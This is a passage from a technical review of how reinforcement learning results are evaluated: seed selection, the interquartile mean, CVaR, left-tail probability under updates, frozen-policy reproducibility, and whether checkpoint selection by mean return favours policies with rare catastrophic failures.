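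Averaging only the best runs describes a lucky subset of the algorithm's policies. Patterson and colleagues are also wary of dropping outliers, a milder practice. They compare a trained agent to a laboratory rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly, but Patterson and colleagues point out that biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a failed seed, so excluding it removes evidence about the algorithm.

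Another common practice is to report the highest score from any point in training. When Henderson and colleagues ran one implementation of TRPO on HalfCheetah, its average return was 3,576 and its maximum was 5,197, 45% higher. On Hopper, the maximum was 60% higher than the average. Several of the papers they compared reported only the maximum, so readers could not compare those results with averages reported elsewhere.

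The evaluation protocol can determine which algorithm appears better. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations made during training on Atari 100k, and claimed an improvement on an older method called DER. Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way and got results far above those reported for CURL. When both methods were scored consistently, with many more runs, DER scored higher.

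Tuning on the seeds that a paper then reports has a similar effect. Mania and colleagues did this openly, to match the three-seed comparisons common at the time. For each task, they tried a grid of hyperparameter settings on three fixed seeds, then reported the results on those seeds for the setting that reached a target return in the fewest episodes. On Walker2d, the tuned method reached the target in an average of 24,000 episodes. With the same settings on 100 other seeds, it succeeded only 20% of the time. At that rate, three new seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time. Tuning on the reported seeds would produce a gap like this, though the two tests may have defined success differently.

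The SUNRISE study, which introduced another Atari method, tried eight hyperparameter settings on each game, with three runs of each, and reported the best setting for each game. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER with a dummy hyperparameter, so all eight settings were the same algorithm. DER's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's claimed advantage. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of eight identical settings, each averaged over three runs, will score, on average, about 0.8 of the between-run standard deviation above its true mean.

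Agarwal and colleagues argue that the best of N runs of an algorithm A is a single run of a different algorithm, "run A N times and keep the best", which they write as A^N. This is their answer to the usual defence of reporting the best run, that a company would train several policies and deploy the best. Measuring A^N properly means repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, several times. An engineer who wants to know how often a selection rule delivers a dangerous policy also needs to repeat the selection, because each selection gives only one policy.

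Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters with one set of runs, then measuring the chosen setting in a separate experiment. They also distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which aim to show that a system can do something impressive. A demonstration can reasonably use a team's best policy, but it becomes misleading when readers take it as a measurement of the algorithm.

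### Statistics for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues accepted that most researchers can't do many runs, and looked for statistics that work with three to ten. They trained six algorithms (two of them variants of the same method) 100 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games, then drew small samples from those runs to find out what a researcher with only a few would have reported.

The benchmark's usual summary was the median across games of each game's average score, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a typical human scores 1. This median was unreliable. Establishing a true improvement of 25% took about 25 runs per game, and establishing one of 10% took about 100. An algorithm could also score zero on nearly half the games without lowering the median. A very high score on a single game can distort the mean. Two algorithms on the full Atari benchmark scored more than 50 times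 the human level on James Bond, which pulled up their averages across all the games.

Their preferred replacement is the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the mean of the middle 50% of runs pooled across all the games. It uses more of the data than the median does, and one game with extreme scores can't dominate it. In their tests, it had much narrower intervals than the median with the same number of runs.

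They also recommend reporting an interval with every summary, calculated with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each game and takes the middle 95% of the resulting summaries. For summaries across many games, the interval was accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single game, even 30 runs were often too few, which is a serious limit for an engineer, who usually has one task.

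The third tool is a performance profile, which plots, for every possible score τ, the fraction of runs that scored higher than τ:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs on each, x is the score of one run, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The curve starts at 100% for very low scores and falls to zero, so a group of failed runs appears as an early drop.

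When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published comparisons, many claimed advances became doubtful. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating the method it was reported to improve on. On a set of robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten.

The paper advises against significance tests, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended, because researchers read "not significant" as "no difference". For example, one algorithm's advantage over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed that it was real.

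Many researchers have since adopted the IQM. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration methods, uses the IQM with bootstrap intervals, along with the mean and median, and calls this the "community accepted way" in its answer to a conference's question about error bars. The paper uses five seeds.

### Eight runs, two of them collapsed

The IQM was designed to resist outliers, both low and high. Suppose a researcher trains two methods on one task with eight seeds each. Method A scores 3, 5, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, so two of its runs collapsed. Method B scores 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 and 97.

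| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| IQM | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Median | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Mean | 75.6 | 93.5 |
| Mean of the two worst runs | 4 | 90.5 |
| Average shortfall from a target of 100 | 24.8 | 6.5 |
| Runs scoring above 50 | 75% | 100% |

The IQM for method A is the average of 97, 98, 99 and 100, so it would still be 98.5 if the two collapsed runs had scored −5,000. A researcher who reported only the IQM would rank method A first, and readers could not tell from that score that a quarter of the method's runs had failed.

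The other recommended statistics do reveal the collapsed runs. The last row of the table is one point on the performance profile, which would drop to 75% at a score of 5 and stay there until 97. Agarwal and colleagues call the shortfall from a target the optimality gap, and they also suggest reporting the mean of the worst 25% of runs. Even the 95% bootstrap interval for method A's IQM is wide enough to be a warning. It runs from below 30 to about 100 because about a third of the resampled sets contain three or more collapsed runs, too many for the trimming to remove.

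Chan and colleagues had already built this distinction into their measures. They use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, for ordinary spread, and CVaR for the bad tail, which the interquartile range leaves out. They measure risk across runs as the CVaR of the final scores, which is 4 for the worst 25% of method A's runs. Within a run, they apply CVaR to drops between one evaluation and the next, and to the total fall from the run's earlier peak. They tested five algorithms on robot control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

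### Comparing algorithms and choosing a policy

Defenders of the IQM can reasonably reply to the example of the eight runs that the metric was designed to compare algorithms across a suite of tasks, not to choose a policy to deploy. Agarwal and colleagues say their paper is about the reliability of evaluation, and refer to Chan and colleagues for the reliability of the algorithms themselves. They also suggest that performance profiles of episode returns could help measure the algorithms' reliability, even on a single task.

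A team that can do several training runs might also be right to prefer method A, because it could easily spot and discard the two collapsed runs and keep one that scores about 100. Method B's runs score at most 97. The IQM is misleading for a team that can do only one run, because with method A that team would have a 25% chance of ending up with a useless policy. The mean, or the mean of the worst runs, is more relevant to that team.

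Each of the eight scores is an average over test episodes, so neither team has yet learned anything about rare catastrophes. The collapsed runs are policies that nearly always do badly. One of the six runs that look healthy could be a policy that does well in 199 episodes out of 200 and fails disastrously in the other.

Trimming can make such a policy harder to notice. Suppose all eight seeds produce policies like the risky one, which returns −5,000 in one episode in 200 on average and 105 in the rest. If the researcher tests each policy for ten episodes, the mean across the eight runs is exactly 105 in 67% of experiments, the ones with no catastrophe in any of the 80 episodes. The IQM is 105 in more than 99% of experiments, because it drops the two lowest runs and so stays at 105 when up to two policies have catastrophes. With 100 episodes each, the mean is 105 in 2% of experiments and the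 IQM in 33%.

Applying the IQM to the episodes of one policy would be worse. The IQM leaves out the worst quarter of episodes, which contains all of the risky policy's catastrophes, so with a long enough test it would settle at 105 for the risky policy and 100 for the safe one. More episodes would not correct this, as they would for the mean. The interquartile range would also miss the catastrophes, since it would be zero for both policies. The CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes, which Chan and colleagues recommend for a fixed policy, would be 100 for the safe policy and about −406 for the risky one.

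A few researchers do measure this. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) studies how the choice of reward affects agents that defend computer networks. It uses Chan and colleagues' measures, including the CVaR across episodes of a fixed policy.

An engineer choosing a policy therefore needs a different experiment from a researcher comparing algorithms. The researcher needs many training runs, and 100 test episodes per run are usually enough, because the differences between seeds soon outweigh the noise within each run. The engineer needs many test episodes from the particular policy that the company will deploy. Training ten more seeds would not show how often that policy fails, and would add ten candidates whose failure-free test results might be luck.

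Clary and colleagues recommend reporting a policy's whole distribution of scores, partly because running a trained policy for more games in simulation takes far less computing than training new policies. Their 100 games per policy were enough to show the two peaks on Q\*bert, where both kinds of result were common. But if 100 episodes of the risky policy contained no catastrophe, its performance profile would stay at 100% and then drop to zero at 105, with no sign of the left tail.

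## Policies with the same average and different chances of failure

The safe and risky policies are invented, but training may produce pairs like them. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found many policies for simulated robots with about the same average return and very different chances of failure. However, it counted failures after a small change to the policy, so the result's relevance to deployment depends on how closely those failures are connected to failures of an unchanged policy.

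### One more training update

Training changes a policy in small steps called updates. For each update, the algorithm draws a random batch of recorded experience, estimates which changes to the neural network's weights would raise the return, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A different batch would have produced a slightly different policy.

Rahn and colleagues measured how much a single update can change a policy's return. They made 1,000 copies of a saved policy, gave each copy one update from its own random batch, and ran each copy for one episode. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every episode began from the same position, so all the variation in the 1,000 returns came from the updates.

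They did this for 600 policies, taking 10 checkpoints from each of 20 seeds for three standard algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. The main experiments used four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant.

To describe the bad outcomes, they defined the left-tail probability,

$$\mathrm{LTP}(Y) = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right],$$

where Y is the return after one update and the mode is its most common value. If most updated copies score about 3,000, the left-tail probability is the share that score below 1,500. They used the mode because a long tail pulls the mean away from what most copies do. The threshold moves with the policy, so a policy that always scores badly has a left-tail probability of zero. The formula also assumes positive returns and would miss a catastrophe that scores −5,000, though the researchers note that the idea extends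 to returns with any lower limit.

Policies with similar mean returns after an update had very different left-tail probabilities, or chances that an update would lead to an unexpectedly low return. This probability was zero for some policies and up to roughly 10% for many others. Returns also varied a lot after single updates on four Atari games, but their distributions had other shapes, which the left-tail probability did not always describe well.

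The clearest example is a pair of SAC policies for Hopper with similar returns. One has a curved gait that is sometimes faster but unstable, while the other has an upright gait that can be slower but is very stable. After 10,000 separate updates to each policy, the returns of the curved gait had a thick left tail, while those of the upright gait stayed close to their mean. An engineer comparing only average returns would have had no reason to prefer the upright gait.

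Rahn and colleagues found further evidence that policies with similar average returns can differ in their chance of very low returns. They trained new networks to imitate the actions of TD3 policies. On Walker2d, the copies' mean post-update returns correlated strongly with the originals' (0.97), but their left-tail probabilities correlated only weakly (0.22). On HalfCheetah, the left-tail correlation was 0.98, so how well copying preserves the tail depends on the task.

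### How the failures happen

An updated policy could get a low return by walking a little worse at every step, or by walking normally and then falling. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues picked ten TD3 policies for each robot, all with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy they compared two updated copies, one with a return within 10% of the mean and one with a return below half the mode.

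In nearly every pair, the two copies earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d, the misstep ended the episode, and the copy lost only the reward for the remaining steps. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early. There, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and went back to earning at the old rate. Watching the reward early in an episode would therefore not reveal which copy was about to fail.

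### Rejecting updates that lengthen the tail

Rahn and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions and ran the mixtures. The return often collapsed when the two policies came from different training runs, but rarely when they came from the same run, even if more than 100,000 updates separated them and one was much more stable than the other. This suggested that an unstable policy often has a stable policy with a similar return nearby in weight space, and that ordinary training has no particular tendency to move towards it.

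They therefore added a check to TD3:

1. Starting from the current policy, try many random single updates, run each resulting policy, and calculate the CVaR of the returns. They found that the average of the worst 10% worked best.
2. Let TD3 make a real update.
3. Try many random single updates from the new policy, and calculate the CVaR again.
4. Keep the real update if the new CVaR is no more than a small tolerance below the old one. Otherwise, restore the network and the stored experience to their previous state.

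The procedure uses CVaR because an algorithm could lower the left-tail probability by making a policy uniformly bad, but that policy would have a poor CVaR. In tests that started from at least ten policies per robot and repeated each trial five times, the procedure reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did after only 40 updates. It needs a lot of computation because deciding on one update takes many simulated episodes.

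In a later replication, *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO policies on the same four robots, with and without this kind of rejection, using ten seeds each. Rejection reduced the standard deviation of the returns after an update from 106 to 89 on Ant, from 234 to 207 on Hopper and from 799 to 643 on Walker2d, but raised it from 265 to 370 on HalfCheetah. The original experiment used a different algorithm, a different measure and a much shorter stretch of training, so these results don't contradict it, but they do suggest that the procedure's benefit is modest and depends on the task.

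Jabs and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation and penalises skewness or kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) in the returns that the algorithm predicts. The kurtosis version reduced the standard deviation on Walker2d by 75%, to 196, but raised it on HalfCheetah to 413. A standard deviation can't show whether the remaining spread lies above or below the usual return. This matters for the skewness version because its formula, as printed, subtracts the signed skewness, so it lowers the estimated value of situations with rare windfalls and raises that of situations with rare disasters.

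### Updated policies and frozen policies

Suppose a policy for the parcel robot has a left-tail probability of 10%. If the engineer stops training and runs the policy with its weights fixed, from the same starting position in the same deterministic simulator, it will produce the same return every time. The 10% is the chance that one more update would have turned it into a policy that fails from this position, not the failure rate of the policy itself.

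The two faults also differ in how easily a test finds them. An updated copy that falls will fall every time from that starting position, so a single test episode from there exposes it. The risky policy from the earlier examples has one fixed set of weights and fails in one episode in 200, so short tests can miss it.

The left-tail probability matters directly when, for example, an engineer keeps training a robot after deployment or a library returns the last policy of a run untested. In both cases, the policy results from an update on a random batch, the kind of change Rahn and colleagues studied. They advise against simply deploying the policy from the end of a run, and their data support that advice.

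Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a small left tail may "possibly" also cope better with unexpected disturbances during deployment. They did not test this directly, which would mean freezing the 600 policies, running each from thousands of random starting positions, and checking whether those with a high left-tail probability fall more often. They did check other starting positions for three TD3 runs on Ant and Walker2d, and the tails remained long, but those failures also came after policy updates.

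There is a theoretical reason to expect a connection. A change in the weights and a change in the robot's position both nudge its path slightly, and what happens next depends on whether the gait absorbs the nudge or amplifies it. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this. If it is positive, the gap between two nearby paths grows by a factor of about e^λ at every step. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved that for a deterministic policy, the same exponent governs how sharply the discounted return V can change with the starting state s:

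$$|V(s') - V(s)| \le C\,\|s' - s\|^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda},$$

where γ is the discount factor and C is a constant. The result holds when λ is greater than −log γ, and the same p appears in the matching bound for changes to the weights. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, p is about 0.1. Making the nudge a thousand times smaller then only halves the bound on the change in return.

This is evidence that both kinds of sensitivity have a common cause. But the theorem bounds how much the return can change and doesn't give the probability of a bad change. It also applies to infinite episodes with discounted rewards, whereas Rahn and colleagues summed undiscounted rewards over at most 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues point out that with a finite horizon and smooth dynamics, the return is a smooth function of the weights, although it can still be very steep.

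Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the sensitivity that the theory predicts. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 (which learns a model of its environment) on seven simulated control tasks, with three seeds each, then froze the weights and slightly changed the starting state. On the four walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced policies with positive Lyapunov exponents. When they changed the torso angle of a walking robot by five ten-thousandths of a degree, its path diverged after about 50 steps and its total reward changed substantially, even though the policy did well on average. On the three simpler tasks, the SAC and TD3 policies corrected small disturbances.

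Young and Pugeault contrast their disturbances of the state with the weight changes that Rahn and colleagues studied. Their results show that a frozen policy's returns can vary widely from almost identical starts, which the earlier work did not show. The results don't show how often such a policy fails, and divergence is not always harmful. On a pole-balancing task, Dreamer V3's paths diverged but stayed in a region with high rewards.

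Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy "flat" if changing its weights by up to some size ℰ does not alter its expected return. They argue that changing such a policy's actions by up to roughly ‖J‖ℰ does not alter its expected return either, where J measures how strongly the actions respond to the weights. The intuition is that a harmless change to the weights produces a harmless change to the actions.

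In a navigation example, ordinary PPO learned the shortest route, which passes through a narrow gap between two obstacles where a slight disturbance causes a collision. A version of PPO trained to find flat regions kept a safer distance from the obstacles.

The argument gives a reason to trust a flat policy, but it doesn't imply that a policy in a noisy neighbourhood is fragile once frozen. Flatness is also much stricter than a low left-tail probability, because it requires the return to stay the same after every small change, not just after most random updates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with explicit assumptions, including that the reward varies smoothly with the action. That assumption fits walking tasks poorly, since a slightly different step can cause a fall.

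### Rerunning the same policy

Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return* (2023), measured the variation that matters more directly in deployment, between runs of one frozen policy. Their example is a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. Policy B makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer B. They call the ability to perform similarly from run to run "policy reproducibility", and measure its absence by the median absolute deviation,

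$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\bigl(|R - \mathrm{median}(R)|\bigr),$$

where R is the set of returns. They then score a policy by its lower confidence bound,

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi,$$

where P is the average return, σ is the spread between runs (normally the MAD) and α is a number that the user chooses. With α = 0, the score is the average return. Despite the name, it isn't a confidence interval for the average, which would narrow as the engineer ran more tests.

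They trained policies for Ant and HalfCheetah with SAC, TD3 and evolution strategies (ES). ES tries many slightly altered copies of a policy and moves its weights towards the copies with the highest returns. They also added R-ES, a version of ES that rewards a small spread as well as a high average. They trained ten seeds for each setting and ran each final policy 256 times, under five kinds of randomness: random starting positions alone, or with added noise in the actions, observations, rewards or weights.

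SAC had the highest average in six of the ten combinations of robot and noise. Ranked by the lower confidence bound, with α = 2,000 for Ant and 200 for HalfCheetah, it lost first place in all six, to R-ES in five of them and to TD3 in one. (The published table prints TD3's winning score as positive, but the formula shows that it should be negative.)

Those values of α are very large. On Ant with random starting positions, SAC averaged 7,269 with a MAD of 1.70, and R-ES averaged 5,156 with a MAD of 0.11. R-ES scores higher only if a user is willing to give up more than 1,300 points of average return to lower the MAD by one point. On HalfCheetah, the MADs are about 100 to 280, so multiplying them by 200 makes the average almost irrelevant.

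The appendix to *Beyond Expected Return* repeats the scoring with the standard deviation in place of the MAD and α = 2. SAC then loses first place in only one of the six cases, Ant with action noise. The table compares the two versions for Ant with random starting positions, using rough standard deviations worked out from the published scores.

| Algorithm | Average return | MAD | Score with MAD, α = 2,000 | Standard deviation | Score with standard deviation, α = 2 |
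|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 | about 770 | 5,722 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 | about 800 | 3,199 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 | about 50 | 5,202 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 | about 20 | 5,115 |

The difference between the MAD and the standard deviation is the most useful evidence here about rare failures. Half of SAC's returns are within about 1.7 points of the median, but the standard deviation is about 450 times larger, so a few runs must be very far from the rest. SAC's median return (7,436) is higher than its average, so these are mostly bad runs. If all the bad runs were equally bad, these figures would fit a policy that scores about 3,700 points below normal in one run out of 22. This is only a rough calculation, since each figure summarises ten seeds, but it suggests that the frozen policies usually perform almost identically and occasionally lose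 half their return.

The MAD doesn't capture these runs because a median isn't affected by how extreme the results are in fewer than half of the runs. In the breakfast example, if all of policy A's good breakfasts are equally good, its MAD is zero, like B's, so the lower confidence bound is the same for both policies at any α. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because outliers have little effect on it when there are few test runs. That makes sense when outliers are measurement errors, but here an outlier may be a real failure, such as the burned eggs.

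The choice between the MAD and the standard deviation also matters for the earlier risky policy, which has a failure rate of one in 2,000 and an expected return of 102.4. Its MAD is zero, so a lower confidence bound that uses the MAD still ranks it above the safe policy. With the standard deviation (about 114) and α = 1, it scores about −12 and ranks below the safe policy. If no failures occurred during testing, though, both versions would score the risky policy at 105.

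Even when there are enough test runs, the standard deviation penalises windfalls as well as disasters, which CVaR does not.

### Why evolution strategies were steadier

On Ant, ES and R-ES had smaller spreads than SAC and TD3 under every kind of noise. The results on HalfCheetah were less clear, because TD3 had a smaller MAD than plain ES in four of the five cases. Flageat and colleagues suggest that ES tends to find policies whose neighbours also do well, because it scores a policy by the average return of its altered copies. This may also keep ES away from less reproducible policies with higher returns, which would explain its lower average on Ant.

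More recent measurements support the first part of this explanation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large the changes to a trained policy's weights had to be before half of 64 altered copies could no longer solve the task. On a set of simple control and grid-world tasks, ES policies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the threshold for solving the task.

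These findings link ES to both kinds of stability. Its policies tolerate changes to their weights and, at least on Ant, behave more consistently when frozen. But the findings come from different tasks and policies, so they don't show that the more tolerant of two ES policies would also be the more consistent.

### Frozen policies in newer studies

A large robot policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even when its weights and the seed are fixed. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) studied frozen policies that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. When the researchers ran a policy three times with the same seed, 39–60% of seeds produced both successes and failures. If a seed has a probability q of success, three independent runs produce both outcomes with probability 3q(1 − q), which peaks at 75% when q = 1/2. So for many seeds the outcome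 was close to a coin toss. These failures are common enough that a test of modest length would reveal them.

An agent's average return and its rate of catastrophes can also rise together, even when its weights are frozen. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) tested a trained agent for the survival game Craftax, letting it explore several possible continuations during play and commit to the most promising one. The average return rose, and the share of episodes below the old average fell from 34.5% to 27.5%. However, the share of catastrophic episodes rose from 3.0% to 6.1%, and the 95% interval for that increase was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

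An engineer choosing between the two versions by average return would pick the one that fails about twice as often. The researchers caution that the two sets of episodes came from different mixtures of runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. They had expected a wider spread because the method selects each continuation for its high estimated value.

*BlinkMimic* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid to copy a library of recorded human movements. Even after the average return had reached its target, a few movements still failed at particular moments. Failures during training were also a poor guide to failures afterwards, because the training policy is noisier than the deployed one, which uses an average of the weights from recent training.

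Every 125 training iterations, the system runs the averaged policy through the entire library under deployment conditions and records the second when each failure occurs. It then starts 15% of practice episodes around those moments. These tests directly measure the failures of the policy the engineer will use, but they require a separate simulator and many more test episodes.

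## Experiments that test the selection rule itself

To test whether choosing by average return favours policies with rare failures, a researcher would have to train a real pool of policies, apply several selection rules to it, and run each chosen policy long enough for rare failures to appear. Echevarrieta and colleagues took the first two steps on a large scale, and their results are the best evidence for choosing by average return.

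### Validation episodes against simpler rules

The experiments used PPO on seven simulated tasks, with 30 seeds for each. The tasks were a lunar lander, a two-legged walker called BipedalWalker, and the Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d robots. The mean return from the same 500 starting positions served as the true value of each policy in a training run.

They then compared the three library rules, which keep the last policy, the best policy on training episodes, or the best policy on validation episodes. Each validation test had five episodes, and together the tests used about 20% as much computing as the training did.

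Performance often falls during training, so the benefit of testing depends on how far it has fallen when training stops. Echevarrieta and colleagues call this drop degradation and define it as

$$\delta = \frac{B - C}{B - \min(C, A)},$$

where B is the expected return of the best policy so far, C is that of the current policy, and A is the average over all the policies so far. If the best policy returns 3,000, the average is 2,000 and the current policy returns 2,500, the degradation is 0.5. It is 0 when the current policy is the best so far, and 1 when the current policy is no better than the average. The median ranged from 0.02 on the lunar lander to 0.44 on Walker2d.

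The researchers compared the rules at every point in training, as if the run had stopped there. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named rule won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation against last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation against training episodes | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training episodes against last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

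Across all conditions, validation picked the better policy in about 66% of comparisons and tied in 8%, so using the last policy did better in roughly a quarter. Validation's advantage was largest late in training. Once performance had levelled off, it beat the last policy in 81% of cases, even when degradation was low.

The 100% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because high degradation is defined as the last policy being far below the best one, so almost any other choice would beat it. The comparison with the training-episode rule is more informative, because the definition of degradation doesn't refer to that rule's choice.

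The usual gain from validation was also modest. The researchers scored each choice on a scale from 0, for the worst policy of the run so far, to 1, for the best. To account for the computing that validation used, they compared it with the best policy the run could have reached by spending the same computing on more training. Validation's median score was above 0.75 in all 21 combinations of task and training stage. The medians of the other two rules were also above 0.75 in every combination except the early stage of training on Ant, where both were below 0.25.

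Two features of the experiment favoured validation. The researchers chose validation's settings from a grid to get the highest average score, whereas the last-policy rule has no settings to tune. They also gave every checkpoint in a run the same five starting positions, which Stable-Baselines3 does not do by default. The experiment therefore tested a somewhat better version of validation than most engineers run.

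### When the true value is also a mean

Validation did better because it found policies with a higher mean return over 500 episodes. That is the right measure if the goal is a high expected return, and on these tasks five episodes estimated it surprisingly well. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked all the policies in a run by their mean return over five episodes, then again by their mean over 500 other episodes. The rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the task. The rankings included weak policies from early in training, which are easy to tell from good ones, so the correlation among the best few candidates is probably lower.

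The study can't show whether the chosen policies were riskier than the rejected ones, because it used a mean both to select policies and to judge them at the end. Suppose validation picks the risky policy, which has a failure rate of one in 2,000, and the last policy of the run is the safe one. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 episodes contains a catastrophe, in which case the study would count the risky choice as a win for validation. Even if expected return were measured perfectly, the result would be the same, because the risky policy has the higher expected return at that failure rate.

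The researchers tuned the test length to estimate the mean accurately within a limit on computing. They settled on five episodes because short, frequent tests tracked the mean well. But a test that short almost always misses a catastrophe that happens in one episode out of 200.

The experiment already produces 500 returns for every policy, so checking risk would take little extra work. Averaging the worst 25 returns of each selected policy would give its CVaR at 5%. If the policies chosen by validation had a lower CVaR than the last policies, that would be evidence that selecting by the mean lengthens the left tail.

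### A checkpoint with the highest mean and five catastrophes

The experiments in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) come closer to this check because they include the worst episodes. The researchers trained agents with A2C, using world models (learned simulators) taken from nine stages of the world model's own training. They saved 20 checkpoints of each agent, ran each checkpoint for 100 episodes, and counted every return below −100 as a catastrophe. For each agent, they reported the checkpoint with the highest mean return and the one whose worst episode had the highest return.

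For the agent that used the earliest of these simulators, the checkpoint with the highest mean averaged 178.3 and had five catastrophes in its 100 episodes. The checkpoint with the best worst episode averaged 141.3 and had none. An engineer who ranked by the mean would have kept the first checkpoint, even though its failures were visible in the test. The worst failure scored −120.8, about 300 points below the average, and five failures that bad lower the mean of 100 episodes by only about 15 points. A longer test would not have helped, because the mistake was ranking by the wrong quantity.

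Avoiding the catastrophes lowered this agent's average return by 37 points, and the reduction varied a lot between agents. With one simulator, the highest-mean checkpoint averaged 217.5 and the safest 191.3. With another, the highest-mean checkpoint had the best average of all the agents, 223.3, but the safest averaged only 65.0. The researchers call the checkpoint with the best worst episode more useful to deploy. They picked the nine simulators deliberately rather than at random, so the results show that choosing by the mean can go wrong in this way, but not how often it does.

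The safest checkpoint's clean record may also be due to luck. It was the only one of the 20 checkpoints with no catastrophes, but if all 20 had a 3% chance of catastrophe in each episode, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one checkpoint would have none in 100 independent episodes. Choosing a checkpoint by its worst episode therefore doesn't remove the winner's curse, and the chosen checkpoint would need a new test.

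### Keeping the checkpoint with the best worst episode

A widely used training algorithm already selects in this way. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) introduced TD7 in *For SALE*. It adds several components to TD3, including a checkpointing rule. They were responding to sudden drops in TD3's performance. In the last million steps of a five-million-step run, each evaluation had about a 30% chance of being followed, within the next ten, by one at least 50% worse.

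The rule works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and run it for up to 20 episodes, which also serve as training data.
2. Stop early if any episode scores no higher than the current checkpoint's worst episode.
3. If the policy gets through all 20 episodes, save it as the new checkpoint and record its worst return.
4. Resume training, with one update for each step of the episodes just played.

During the first 750,000 steps, each test is a single episode, because long tests slow down early learning. With 50-episode tests from the start, the average return on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 6,658, compared with 15,031 for the standard version. When the longer tests begin, the algorithm multiplies the checkpoint's recorded score by 0.9, since a single-episode score may be high by luck.

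Fujimoto and colleagues say that, practical considerations aside, the best approach would be to compare policies by their average performance over as many trials as possible. Because they can run only a few trials, they use the minimum, which penalises unstable policies more heavily and saves episodes. So they treat the minimum as a remedy for a poor estimate of the mean, without claiming that the worst episode matters more than the average.

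They also compared the minimum with the mean as a selection rule. The table gives the average return after five million steps, with 95% confidence intervals across ten seeds.

| Selection rule | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, up to 20 episodes | 18,165 ± 255 | 4,075 ± 225 | 7,397 ± 454 | 10,133 ± 966 | 10,281 ± 588 |
| Mean, always 20 episodes | 18,137 ± 417 | 4,061 ± 160 | 7,347 ± 459 | 9,866 ± 804 | 9,850 ± 497 |
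| Mean, with early stopping | 17,943 ± 291 | 4,217 ± 9 | 6,845 ± 476 | 9,614 ± 849 | 10,784 ± 188 |
| No checkpoints | 18,328 ± 331 | 3,851 ± 372 | 6,519 ± 209 | 10,388 ± 1,024 | 9,521 ± 820 |

Selecting checkpoints by the minimum scored higher than selecting by the 20-episode mean on all five robots, but only by 0.2% to 4.4%, and the intervals overlap in every case. Compared with the mean with early stopping, the minimum scored higher on three robots and lower on two. Using checkpoints at all made a clear difference only on Walker2d, where the average rose by 13%.

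On this evidence, choosing by the worst episode doesn't measurably reduce average return. The table contains only average returns, so it can't show whether the rule has a safety benefit. Someone worried about rare failures could still have a reason to use it, since any such benefit would come without a measurable loss in average return. The intervals cover only the spread between seeds.

With the original risky and safe policies, choosing by the mean and choosing by the minimum always pick the same policy in a 20-episode test. There is a 90% chance that the risky policy has no catastrophe during the test. It then wins on both measures, because neither includes a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it has one, its mean falls to about −150 and its minimum to −5,000, and it loses on both.

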